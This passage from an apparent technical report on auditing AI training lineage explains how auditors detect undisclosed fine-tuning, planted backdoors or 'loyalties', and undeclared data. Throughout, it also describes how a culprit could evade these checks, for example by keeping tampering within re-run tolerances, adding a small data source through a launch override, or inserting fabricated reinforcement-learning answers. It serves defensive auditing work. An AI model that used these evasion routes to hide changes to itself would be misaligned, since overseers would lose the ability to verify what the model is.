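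Adapters were much harder to detect. In a model with half a billion weights, 256 steps of LoRA training moved the weights about as far as one step of full training. But Chauvin and colleagues used a very low learning rate, and an adapter that instils a new behaviour would probably move the weights further. They also tracked 189 public endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. None of the providers they contacted explained the changes, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It would work best as a cheap way to flag possible changes between audits.

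Outsiders have trouble interpreting any difference they find. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), honest providers choose their own system prompts, sampling settings and software, usually without documenting them. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises several existing tests because they flag such choices as model substitution. An auditor with inside access can avoid much of this problem by running the registered model in the same configuration. When the random seed was also fixed, the method in *DiFR* (2025) distinguished 4-bit compression from the reference model almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

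These comparisons cover only the requests that the auditor sends. *API-TAIL* treats a provider that swaps models on a small share of requests as the hard case. An adapter that loads only for certain customers would be even harder to detect, because the auditor's requests might never trigger it. Checks on live traffic are better suited to these cases. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records hashed intermediate results for each request, and the client recomputes a chosen part of the calculation inside secure hardware. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose using such hardware to confirm that the code and weights are the same in testing and deployment. They caution that current AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

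### Testing whether one model descends from another

A model's weights contain some evidence of their ancestry, which helps when records are missing or suspect. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models started from independent random weights. Each layer has thousands of hidden units whose order is arbitrary, but a unit normally keeps its position throughout training. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If unit 1 pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on, the models almost certainly share an origin, because the units of independent models would pair in a scrambled order.

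Among 210 pairs of models, the tests correctly identified all 69 related ones, including one in which a model had trained on 750 billion more tokens after splitting from its parent. The p-values are exact under the test's assumptions, so an auditor using a 1 per cent threshold would wrongly link about one independent pair in a hundred. Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat the basic version by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. A more robust version still worked after shuffling and the retraining of individual layers, but its p-values have no mathematical guarantee.

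Thakur and Khoury compute a similarity score instead, close to 1 for relatives and close to 0 for strangers. In their experiments on small language models, the average scores were:

| Relation to the original model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Compressed copy | 0.999 |
| Adapter merged in | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned for one pass through the data | 0.980 |
| Distilled student with fresh weights | 0.002 |
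| Independent model | 0.003 |

The score separated the pairs perfectly, but there were only 45 of them. On public models, it was 0.995 for the chat version of Llama 2 and 0.336 for a version with extensive further training on code. Seven independent models all scored below 0.001.

Neither method would reveal a short extra tuning stage between two known relatives, because the tampered model and the honest one both descend from the declared checkpoint and both pass. Suppose the honest fine-tuned model would have scored 0.980 and a secret adapter lowered that to 0.978. The auditor sees only 0.978 and has no reason to expect a different score. The score also does not show which model came first, and Zhu and colleagues cannot distinguish a parent and child from two children of the same parent.

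Ogawa and colleagues try to recover the direction of descent. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and later descendants partly inherit the increase. In 25 family trees, most with seven models, their main method identified the right parent 74 per cent of the time when it had the actual training examples and 56 per cent when it had similar ones. Random guessing in a seven-model tree would be right 17 per cent of the time. The method assumes that no intermediate model is missing and that the auditor knows every fine-tuning task. An undisclosed stage would violate at least one of those assumptions.

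Descent tests are more useful at the ends of the chain. They can show that a model supposedly trained from scratch began as somebody else's. Zhu and colleagues used one to link a leaked model from the French company Mistral to Llama 2. Descent tests can also show that a deployed file has no connection to the audited chain. If the auditor knows the order of the training data, which a training transcript includes, the tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) can check for descent without access to the suspect model's weights.

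### A deployed file that matches no checkpoint

In another invented case, a company declares a fine-tuning run and registers its last three checkpoints at 16 bits per weight. The deployed file's hash matches none of them. The company says its engineers averaged the three checkpoints and compressed the result to 4 bits, but nobody registered the average. This is plausible because both steps are routine and either would change nearly every weight.

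The auditor asks for the 16-bit file from just before compression, which splits the gap into two parts that can be checked separately.

Averaging weights is simple arithmetic, so the auditor repeats it. The hash may still differ, because adding numbers in a different order can change the last digit, but the weights themselves should differ by no more than rounding error. If nobody remembers the proportions of the mix, the auditor can solve for them. The same three proportions must fit billions of weights, so a false explanation is very unlikely to fit.

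Suppose the best mix fits 227 of the model's 291 tensors and leaves a remainder in the other 64. The pattern of the remainder then helps to identify its cause:

| Step | Tensors affected | What is left after subtracting the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Nearly all | Rounding error only |
| Compression | Nearly all | Errors of about half a rounding step or less |
| Merged adapter of rank 16 | Only those it was attached to | A matrix built from 16 simple patterns, plus rounding error |
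| Further full fine-tuning | Nearly all | A change spread over many patterns |

The "simple patterns" come from a standard calculation that splits a matrix into components and gives each a size, called its singular value. Suppose an adapter changed a typical weight by 0.0001 in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. If the adapter's 16 components are equal in size, each has a singular value of about 0.10. At 16 bits, weights near 0.02 can only take values about 0.00012 apart, and the resulting rounding noise has singular values of up to roughly 0.005. The adapter's singular values are about 20 times larger, so they stand out from the noise.

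An auditor with only the 4-bit file would probably miss the adapter. If neighbouring values are 0.005 apart, rounding noise reaches about 0.18 and can hide it. The company should therefore register the uncompressed file as a separate node and declare the compression as an edge.

The auditor can verify that edge by compressing the 16-bit file again, but needs good records. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular repositories of compressed models and found that none recorded everything needed for an exact repeat. In a trial on eight files, they could reproduce one from the published information. With the precise recipe for each tensor and one compiler setting, they reproduced seven on a common type of processor. They also needed the publisher's calibration file, a set of statistics that guides the rounding. When they recalculated it for one model from the same text, 141 of 335 tensors differed.

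If the auditor can't reproduce the compressed weights exactly, they have to decide how much difference to accept. Liu and Tsai found that ordinary variation between computers could mask scattered tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights, and more if the auditor has to allow for a wider range of computers. The adapter in this example would change the 4-bit value of about 2 per cent of the weights in its 64 tensors (0.0001 ÷ 0.005), so the auditor would probably detect it. An adapter a tenth as strong might go undetected, and Liu and Tsai's statistical check missed a small edit aimed at particular weights. Even an exact match doesn't show that the model is safe, because an attacker can craft 16-bit weights that become malicious only after they are correctly compressed. Behaviour tests should therefore use the compressed model.

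The auditor cannot tell from the remainder in the 64 tensors who added it or why. The company may find an adapter that a product team trained to fix the formatting of tables. If adding that adapter to the average reproduces the 16-bit file, the company can declare the missing edge and the auditor can verify the adapter's training run. If nobody can produce such an adapter, the auditor can closely approximate the remainder from the 16 largest components in each tensor, then run the model with and without this approximation and compare the answers.

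## Re-running parts of training to test the record

An unbroken chain of checkpoints is convincing only if each declared run produced the later checkpoint from the earlier one, and matching hashes cannot prove that. An auditor can test it by loading the earlier checkpoint, repeating the declared training and comparing the result with the later checkpoint. Repeating a whole pretraining run would take as much compute as the original, so in most proposals the auditor repeats only a few short segments that the developer could not have predicted.

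### Checking one segment

The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training. Before the auditor chooses what to test, the developer hands over hashes of the checkpoints, the settings and the data in order of use. The auditor then picks segments of the run at random. For each segment, the developer supplies the starting checkpoint, the data and the ending checkpoint. If these files match their hashes, the auditor loads the starting checkpoint and repeats the training steps.

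Besides the weights and the optimiser state, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) restores the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the place in the dataset. If any one of these is missing, re-running an honestly recorded segment can give a result that doesn't match the record.

The auditor also needs a way to measure the difference between two sets of weights. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, use this ratio:

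e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

w stands for the starting weights, w′ for the final weights the developer declared, and ŵ for the final weights the auditor obtained. The double bars mean distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences. If the repeated segment moves the weights by 10 units and ends 0.2 units from the declared checkpoint, e is 0.02. The auditor accepts the segment if e is below a tolerance, δ.

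The developer must hand over the hashes before learning which segments the auditor will check. Otherwise, it could train those segments honestly and fake the rest. In the SciCheck design, the segments are chosen using a public random value that does not exist until the developer has handed over the hashes. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a fixed number of segments is drawn gradually during training, a cheating developer can count the draws and know after the last one that nobody will check the rest of the run. They suggest giving every segment an independent chance of selection, so that nobody can predict later draws from earlier ones.

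### Why honest repeats differ

Berghoff's hash-tree proposal of 2020 already included random sampling of segments, but it relied on training being deterministic, which in practice it often isn't.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

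A GPU divides each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) attributes differences in results between chip types to their different numbers of computing units and memory layouts, which cause them to divide the work differently. Delays in fetching data can also change the order in which the numbers are added. Each training step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences grow.

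Training runs that use the same seed can still produce different weights. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a published model with 150 million weights. The researchers trained a second copy for 7,500 steps with the same seed, code and settings. The two copies differed from each other about as much as the first differed from the published model. An auditor who required identical weights would have rejected all three runs.

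### From Proof-of-Learning to SciCheck

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) allowed for this variation by accepting any result within a tolerance. They wanted to let a developer prove ownership of a stolen model by showing a training record that a thief would lack. The developer saves the weights at intervals, along with the settings and data used at each step. The verifier then repeats the segments with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data.

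The error is measured as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. For a small image classifier, repeating one step gave an error of 0.001, while repeating the whole run gave about 0.96, which is almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Forcing the software to use deterministic operations lowered the full-run error to 0.57, but it slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. It did not help for a larger classifier. Repeating short segments was much more reliable. Saving weights once per pass through the training data, as many developers already do, kept the error well below that of a full repeat.

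Proof-of-Learning also requires evidence about the starting weights. These must either look random or come with a proof of their own, which extends the chain back to an earlier run. On average, the randomness test could distinguish trained weights from freshly initialized ones after seven training steps for the smaller classifier and one step for the larger.

Other researchers later showed that a dishonest developer could forge records that passed these early checks, using less compute than honest training would take. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed two fixes. The first takes the choice of starting weights and data order away from the developer. A program hashes the whole dataset together with a short random number and uses the result as the seed for both. Changing one bit of the data changes the entire order, so a developer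 can't tailor the data to a particular path through training.

The second repair uses the fact that a model briefly does better on text it has just seen. The test compares the loss on a training example d with the average loss on held-out text:

M = average held-out loss − loss on d

M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. In experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, this test exposed invented checkpoints and places where somebody had joined two runs. It could also detect when a developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of a segment's declared data. The auditor needs only about 1 per cent of the examples, and the tests use about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. That is little enough compute to test every segment and fully repeat only the suspicious ones.

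The memorisation test cannot detect extra data, because the auditor does not know which examples to try. Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code amounting to 5 per cent of one segment. The memorisation test missed the addition, but the weights moved unusually far and re-running the segment revealed the mismatch. The segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the addition was about 25 million, more than 80 times the size of the 250-document poisoning set that Banerjee and Aarne describe. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

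In Shavit's monitoring scheme, also from 2023, chips save copies of a model's weights at random moments, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each saved copy, the developer must produce a training transcript that leads to those weights. The inspectors can then re-run segments of the transcript to check it.

Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine for a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, if each chip saved a copy about once every ten days. At a company with 100,000 chips, a run the size of GPT-3's would require about 24,300 inspections a year. A run some 30 times larger would require only 771, because it would leave traces on many more chips. Fine-tuning is harder to catch because it usually uses much less computing. The Saturday job of 304 GPU-hours amounts to 12.7 chip-days, so it would leave 1.3 saved copies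 on average, with about a 28 per cent chance of leaving none.

SciCheck, from November 2026, combines spot checks with a statistical screen. The verifier trains a reference model and uses it to judge whether the submitted run's statistics look normal, then repeats ten randomly chosen 50-step segments. Across three types of small model, SciCheck's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed cheats and false alarms, was between 0.906 and 0.976. It rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest runs.

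Most of this success came from the spot checks. When a cheat replayed genuine statistics to cover for training that never took place, the statistical detectors did little better than chance. The spot checks caught every run in which the cheat had tampered with all the steps, but when cheats fabricated only a tenth of the run, between 31 and 47 per cent of them went undetected.

These results come from models with at most 500,000 weights. The complete procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one retraining, mainly because the verifier had to train the reference model, while the ten spot checks took less than 1.5 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that their protocol would catch tampering with a single segment, for example to plant a backdoor, only 1.5 to 12 per cent of the time. The protocol also does not yet check that each segment starts where the last one ended, so an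 auditor would need to add the chain of hashes.

### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance for differences between a re-run and the recorded result has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same training, but smaller than the change an undisclosed tuning stage would make. There may be no value that meets both conditions.

Suppose an honest segment of a fine-tuning run changes a typical weight by 0.001, and honest repeats differ by 0.00002, or 2 per cent of that movement. A culprit merges in an adapter that changes a typical weight by 0.0001, as in the earlier example of a deployed file that matched no checkpoint, so the error, e, is about 0.10. SciCheck's rule sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error in the verifier's own honest repeats, or 0.20 here, so the adapter would pass. A tolerance of three times the honest error, 0.06, would catch the adapter but also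 reject honest segments more often.

Shorter segments make this easier. If the segment were short enough to change a typical weight by only 0.00025, the same adapter would produce an error of about 0.40. Honest repeats would also have less time to drift apart. However, shorter segments require more checkpoints, and so more storage.

SciCheck's experiments show that a tolerance can be loose enough to let a fabricated run pass. For one type of image model, the calculated tolerances ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because the GPU operations were not exactly repeatable. One fabricated run passed with an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65, even though the verifier had selected a segment in which 15 of the 50 steps never took place.

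Someone could also spread a change over many segments, keeping each part within the tolerance. The auditor starts every repeat from the declared checkpoint, which already contains the earlier changes, so no single check measures the total change. Checking the direction of the errors as well as their size might help, since errors in an honest run should not keep moving the weights in the same direction, but none of these experiments tested this.

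### Making repeats exact

If honest re-runs match the original exactly, the tolerance for differences can be zero. A re-run will then reveal any undeclared change to a checked segment, though not examples planted in the declared data. Xia and colleagues got exact matches by fixing the order of operations and restoring the complete training state. They repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step matched to the last bit.

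The researchers also planted three faults in a 100-step run on a model with 7 billion weights: a false loss value, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and a skipped update. A random audit with ten targets found the false movement report at the eighth target and stopped there, after about 145 seconds. The original training took 363 seconds. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults found both.

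The main burden falls on the developer, who has to use the slower, repeatable operations for the entire run. On the 7-billion-weight model, total training time rose by 13 per cent for short texts and 50 per cent for longer ones. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1 per cent. The auditor needs the same type of chip and software as the developer.

Srivastava and colleagues propose a method that does not require identical chips. The developer and the auditor both compute with more digits than they keep, then round. Rounding removes most small differences, but occasionally one chip rounds up where another rounds down. The developer therefore records the direction of rounding in close cases, and the auditor copies it. This produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU, though the largest model had only 117 million weights. *Hawkeye* (2026) instead reproduces the matrix multiplications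 of Nvidia chips exactly on an ordinary processor.

Exact repeats also make disputes easier to settle. If the auditor repeats a whole run with 10,000 checkpoints and gets a different final model, the two sides can compare hashes of the middle checkpoint, then of the middle checkpoint in whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. They can find the segment where the runs diverged in about 14 comparisons, and a third party then needs to repeat only that segment.

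### How many segments to check

Berghoff gives the chance that random checks miss every false segment. If a of m segments are false and the auditor checks v of them, it is:

P(miss) = (1 − a/m) × (1 − a/(m − 1)) × … × (1 − a/(m − v + 1))

When the auditor checks only a small share of the run, this is close to e^(−av/m), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. For a run with 10,000 segments, and assuming that a check always recognises a false segment, the formula gives:

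| False segments | Chance that 100 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 10% | About 2,600 |
| 100 | 64% | About 294 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 29 |

Random checks are therefore good at catching a developer who faked much of a run to save money, but poor at catching one who tampered with it once. If only one segment is false, the chance of finding it equals the share of the run that the auditor repeats, regardless of segment length.

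If the largest K2 model's pretraining were divided into 10,000 segments, each would be 45 steps long and take about 150 GPU-hours to re-run, based on the lower of the two estimates for the whole run. If one segment were false, checking 100 segments would take 15,000 GPU-hours and have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would need about 1.4 million GPU-hours.

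### Choosing where to look

An auditor can do much better by concentrating on the end of training. Choi and colleagues found that a model's memory of a segment fades as training continues, which suggests that a culprit would prefer to plant a loyalty late. Early segments are still worth checking, because some planted behaviour may survive a great deal of later training.

Late stages also take less compute to repeat. K2's supervised fine-tuning used about 330 billion tokens, so repeating all of it would take roughly 33,000 GPU-hours at the same efficiency. The same compute would cover 2.2 per cent of pretraining segments, chosen at random. If the auditor thinks that any tampering has a 70 per cent chance of being in the fine-tuning stage, repeating the whole stage gives up to a 70 per cent chance of finding it, compared with less than 1 per cent from the random pretraining checks. If a small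 company fine-tunes somebody else's open model, the auditor may be able to repeat everything the company did.

The other clue is an unusually large change in the weights. If the auditor ranks 10,000 segments by this measure and the false one is among the top 100, checking 95 of those at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If it is not in the top 100, these checks will miss it. Large changes also have innocent causes, such as a high learning rate early in training or a new mix of data, so the auditor should compare segments from the same stage.

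Xia and colleagues measured how much such a ranking helps when it is based on the reported loss and the size of each weight update. They altered five steps in each 200-step run and calculated how many checks would give a 90 per cent chance of selecting one of the five. Random sampling needed 74 checks. When they quadrupled the learning rate at the altered steps, the ranked method needed only 19 in all three runs. When they skipped the weight update instead, it needed 92, 33 and 92, so it did worse than random sampling in two of the three runs.

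In timed audits of a smaller model, ranking cut the median time by 49 and 67 per cent for two versions of the learning-rate change, but increased it by 38 per cent for skipped updates. Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks knowing where the alterations were, which a real auditor would not know. A secret tuning stage might resemble either the learning-rate change or the skipped updates. Training hard on unusual text would probably stand out, but a few examples mixed into ordinary batches might not. A culprit can also smooth out a jump, as Berghoff warned, so an auditor should keep some checks for segments chosen at random from the whole run.

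### Reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of the training data during the run. They extend the seed method to ordinary datasets that arrive one after another, with a new seed for each, but the developer must still have each dataset before training on it.

An auditor could still check a reinforcement-learning run in parts if the developer recorded every attempt and score and hashed each batch during the run. The auditor can repeat the weight update from the recorded batch, like any other segment, because the update is ordinary arithmetic. The auditor can also rerun the scoring program on a sample of attempts.

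It is harder to confirm that the model produced the recorded attempts. Suppose a culprit writes 50 answers that favour a principal, gives them high scores and inserts them into a batch. Repeating the weight update would not expose the insertion, because the update did use those answers. The auditor would have to try to regenerate them from the checkpoint that supposedly produced them, using the same random seed.

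The order of additions also causes trouble in text generation because, according to *DiFR*, it depends on how many requests the server is handling at the time. One different token early in an answer can change everything after it. The auditor can avoid this by giving the checkpoint the recorded answer and calculating how likely the model was to produce each token. Answers that somebody else wrote should contain more unlikely tokens, although a culprit could pick answers the model might plausibly have given.

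K2's web-search specialist learned from search results that may have changed since, so the auditor would need stored copies of the pages the specialist saw. Many systems also generate attempts with weights that are a few training steps old, and the record then has to name the exact version used. The experiments described above all used supervised training, so nobody yet knows how often these checks would fail on honestly recorded reinforcement learning.

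### Proofs and trusted hardware

Repeating training requires access to a company's weights and data, and a computer that both sides trust, such as the cluster in Shavit's scheme. For agreements between countries, Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". In an audit of a company, the developer could provide the machines, but its leaders might be able to interfere with the test. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could repeat a chosen segment and save checkpoints more often. The auditor would then choose a shorter stretch between two of those checkpoints, and they would repeat this until the stretch was short enough for the auditor to re-run on its own chips.

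A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for access. It is a cryptographic certificate that a computation followed certain rules, and anyone can check it without seeing the private data. If it covered a whole training run, the auditor would not need to sample or set a tolerance. But these proofs take a long time to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. *Trusting What You Cannot See* reports that proving a 13-billion-weight language model produced a single token, which involves no training, can take up to 15 minutes.

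Xia and colleagues cite two systems from 2025 and 2026, VFT and VeriLoRA, that produce proofs of fine-tuning for LoRA adapters. According to *Trusting What You Cannot See*, VeriLoRA is limited to adapters because proofs require so much computation. A proof also covers only what its designers included. When Xia and colleagues left the training specification out of the commitments for their own exact checker, a provider could switch the base model unnoticed. Leaving out the link to the data allowed a provider to train on undeclared batches.

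Trusted hardware is a cheaper alternative. A protected area of a processor runs approved code and signs a statement of what it ran, and the machine's owner should be unable to interfere. Running all of training inside such an area is still very slow, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a system that trains on ordinary chips and later repeats small blocks, a few layers over a few steps, inside the protected area. The published overheads vary greatly:

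| Method | Model | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of one training step | VGG-11, an image model | 22 minutes for 16 images |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one generated token | 13 billion weights | Up to 15 minutes |
| All training inside trusted hardware | ViT-Large, an image model | About 31 times the normal training time |
| Ordinary training, with sampled blocks repeated in trusted hardware | Qwen3-14B | 11–28% more training time |
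| Repeatable operations, with sampled segments repeated exactly | 7 billion weights | 13–50% more training time |

Each block of the 14-billion-weight model took between 30 and 122 seconds to check, and an auditor can check many at once. Storage is a bigger obstacle. The system kept between 179 and 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would need at least 87 terabytes. Larger blocks save storage but increase the numerical error. The system compares results within a tolerance. The signed statements rely on the hardware's secret keys, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that if an attacker extracts the key from even one GPU, clients lose all the security guarantees.

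## Reviewing training code and configuration for undeclared data or tuning stages

To find examples that somebody added to the data before a run began, an auditor has to compare the code and settings that selected the data with the developer's declaration. Re-running a segment of the run would not reveal these examples.

### How a pipeline decides what a model learns

Suppose a company declares a fine-tuning stage called sft-2 and submits this configuration file:

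```
stage:            sft-2
start_from:       sft-1, final checkpoint
data:
  chat-v7:        0.50
  code-v4:        0.30
  maths-v2:       0.20
steps:            2000
tokens_per_step:  1000000
seed:             17
```

The numbers beside the datasets are mixture weights, which set each source's share of the training tokens. The run processes 2 billion tokens (2,000 × 1 million), so it should take 1 billion from the chat data, 600 million from code and 400 million from maths.

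Developers can measure shares of training data in tokens or in examples, and the two can differ a lot. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for the stages after pretraining, code makes up 8.8 per cent of the fine-tuning examples but 15.7 per cent of the tokens. Shares also change between stages. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues took 47.5 per cent of the text in the first two stages from one collection of web pages, and 20.5 per cent in the third. They also put some fine-tuning data into the third stage, although that stage was still part of pretraining.

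Sampling code turns the sampling weights into an exact order of examples. It also sets how often a small dataset repeats, which can matter as much as the dataset's contents. When Xu and colleagues repeated their small fine-tuning dataset five times, benchmark scores rose, but safety behaviour got worse because the model overfitted to a few refusal examples.

Each training stage has its own configuration, and there can be many. *Rufus-Air* has eight stages after pretraining: one of supervised fine-tuning, then seven of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction-following, three kinds of agent work and, finally, general answer quality.

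In reinforcement learning, much of what the model learns depends on the grader, which scores its attempts. A grader may be a program that runs tests, a reward model trained on people's preferences, or a language model that follows a written rubric. Someone could add a sentence to the rubric to reward answers that favour a principal, without changing the list of datasets.

Finally, engineers can change settings when they launch a job. Training programs commonly read default values from the code, then the configuration file, then anything typed on the command line, with the last value taking precedence. Suppose an engineer starts the stage like this:

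```
train --config sft-2.yaml --set data.style-v1=0.002
```

The run now has four data sources, while the file that the auditor reviewed still lists three.

### Matching the reviewed code to the code that ran

Published code is weak evidence of what a company ran. *What Carries Forward?* quotes scoring rules from the Foundation Model Transparency Index that give developers credit for releasing training code even if it differs from the code they used internally. An auditor with inside access can ask for better evidence.

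A commit identifier is a hash that fixes the exact contents of a code repository. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* is a good example of how to record one. The researchers ran published fine-tuning code, unmodified, at a named commit, and reported the random seeds, the size of each dataset (866,138 examples in one stage and 378,301 pairs in the next) and two changes to the original recipe. However, if an engineer edits files and runs them without committing the changes, the log may still give the last commit. The program that launches jobs should therefore save any uncommitted changes, or block the run until someone commits them.

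The commit usually doesn't specify the exact versions of the hundreds of outside libraries that training code relies on. Companies often package the code and its libraries in a container, and a hash of the container identifies every file in it. Even then, the launch command can attach an outside folder that replaces some of those files, and a program can download more code after it starts. The auditor therefore needs the full launch command, the attached folders, the environment variables (settings that a program inherits from the machine) and the final settings after all overrides. The scheduler or launcher should record these, rather than the training script, which the engineer running the job controls.

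A container hash shows which package ran, but not which source code it came from. If builds are reproducible, meaning the same source always produces an identical package, the auditor can build the reviewed commit and compare the hashes. Making builds reproducible takes some preparation, since timestamps and unspecified library versions can make two builds of the same source differ. If a company cannot do this, a signed build record is the next best evidence.

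Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* describes an attack that even a perfect review of the source code would miss. Thompson altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into a file the machine can run, so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. It also inserted both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson could then restore the compiler's original source code, and any compiler built from that code with the altered compiler would still contain the attack.

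Training pipelines also depend on compiled code that reviewers rarely read, such as data-loading libraries. A tampered loader could add examples that appear nowhere in the visible code. David Wheeler later developed a test for Thompson's attack, which rebuilds the suspect compiler using an unrelated one and checks that the result is identical. Few auditors would do this for every library. It is easier to write a small independent program that works out which examples the run should have used, then compare its output with the batches the run recorded.

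### Reviewing the pipeline

The review starts with a list of every place where data or gradients can enter.

| Place | What to look for | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | A different checkpoint chosen at launch, or an adapter loaded with it | Checkpoint registry |
| Datasets | Sources added by an override, and folders whose contents can change | File hashes taken when the run started |
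| Sampling | Heavy repetition, and weights that change during the run | Tokens taken from each source |
| Formatting | Instructions that the code adds to every example | A sample of finished batches |
| Synthetic data | The model that wrote it and the instructions that model received | Generation logs |
| Filters | A replaced filter, or an exception for one source | Counts before and after filtering |
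| Graders | Rubric changes, bonus points, and information the grader should not see | Stored grader inputs and scores |
| Loss code | Extra terms, or higher weights for some examples | The loss recalculated from a saved batch |
| Changes outside training | Merges, averages and direct edits to weights | Hashes before and after |

The review covers filters because removing data also shapes a model. Banerjee and Aarne describe "algorithm swap" attacks, in which someone replaces a data filter with a less accurate one so that poisoned text gets through. The swap would leave the list of data sources unchanged but would change the container hash.

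Next, the auditor compares the declared mixture with the one the run used. A run can drift from its declared mixture even when the developer was honest. Near the end of training the larger Apertus model, some smaller datasets ran out, which shifted the mixture away from its targets. Xu and colleagues freeze the list of datasets before each stage, because their sampling plan depends on the whole list and a change partway through would repeat or skip documents without warning. An auditor can use this dependence to check for undeclared sources. If sampling is deterministic, running the sampling code with the declared sources and seed should reproduce the recorded order, and an extra source would usually change that order early in the run. This test needs no AI chips. The paper on *SwaFlow* (2026), an openly documented suite of language models, lists the settings of every run, and the released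 code regenerates the data behind any training step.

The auditor then counts the tokens entering and leaving each stage. The number of steps times the tokens per step should equal the tokens taken from all sources, including repeats, plus any padding or markers the code added. The number of tokens prepared, minus those the filters removed and those the run never reached, should equal the number used at least once.

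A second count should cover only the tokens that contribute to the loss. In fine-tuning, the model usually reads a whole conversation but is trained only to predict the answers. For the synthetic long-document tasks in Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues estimate that only 0.05 to 0.3 per cent of the tokens counted towards the loss. A small source made up almost entirely of answers can therefore have more influence than its share of the total tokens suggests.

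Published totals are too coarse for this work. The three main stages of the smaller Apertus model total 4,011 billion tokens, which its report rounds to 4 trillion. The 11 billion tokens lost to rounding are more than five times the size of the whole sft-2 run. Some developers publish far less. Anthropic's (2026) public training summary for Claude Opus 5 gives the amount of data only as a range for each type of content, and the form allows developers to leave out "dynamic datasets". By contrast, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Olmo 3* (2025) come with checkpoints and data from every major stage, so outsiders could attempt much of this review.

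Finally, every stage needs a purpose that the auditor can test. The Transparency Index asks developers to describe either what each stage was for or how it changed the model. An auditor should ask for more, because anybody can write "improves quality" beside a stage. If 40 steps of training appear between reinforcement learning and release, and the company says they fixed the formatting of tables, there should be a complaint about tables that predates the run, somebody who approved the fix, and test results from before and after it. The auditor can also give both checkpoints the same table-formatting tasks. A stage that made no difference isn't necessarily suspicious, since many training ideas fail, but the company should be able to explain why it kept the result.

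### A small source added to a declared run

Suppose the engineer launched sft-2 with the override that added style-v1, a source of 400 short conversations totaling about 400,000 tokens. The loader rescales the four weights to add up to 1, which gives style-v1 about 4 million of the 2 billion tokens. The model therefore trains on each conversation about ten times.

Compute records would not reveal this. If the model were the size of the largest K2 model, the run would take about 200 GPU-hours with or without style-v1, because style-v1 replaces other text. Even if the engineer had added its 4 million tokens without removing anything, the run would have used only 0.4 more GPU-hours. The lineage is also intact, because a declared run started from the declared checkpoint and wrote the registered output. Re-running the recorded batches would reproduce that output exactly.

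The loader's own counts do show a difference:

| Source | Tokens declared | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|
| chat-v7 | 1,000.0 million | 998.0 million |
| code-v4 | 600.0 million | 598.8 million |
| maths-v2 | 400.0 million | 399.2 million |
| Sum of declared sources | 2,000.0 million | 1,996.0 million |
| Whole run | 2,000.0 million | 2,000.0 million |

Each declared source is 0.2 per cent short, which chance alone might explain for any one of them. If the sampler picks examples at random and they average 1,000 tokens, the chat total would typically vary by about 0.7 million tokens. The sum is more informative, because every token must have a source and random sampling cannot leave 4 million tokens unaccounted for.

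The discrepancy could still have an innocent explanation. The run used about 2 million examples, so adding two marker tokens to each would account for 4 million tokens if the source counts leave them out. The auditor can settle this by opening a few saved batches and counting the markers. The captured launch command would settle it faster, since it includes style-v1. If the company didn't keep the command, the auditor can regenerate the order of examples from the declared settings, or check storage logs for other folders that the job read.

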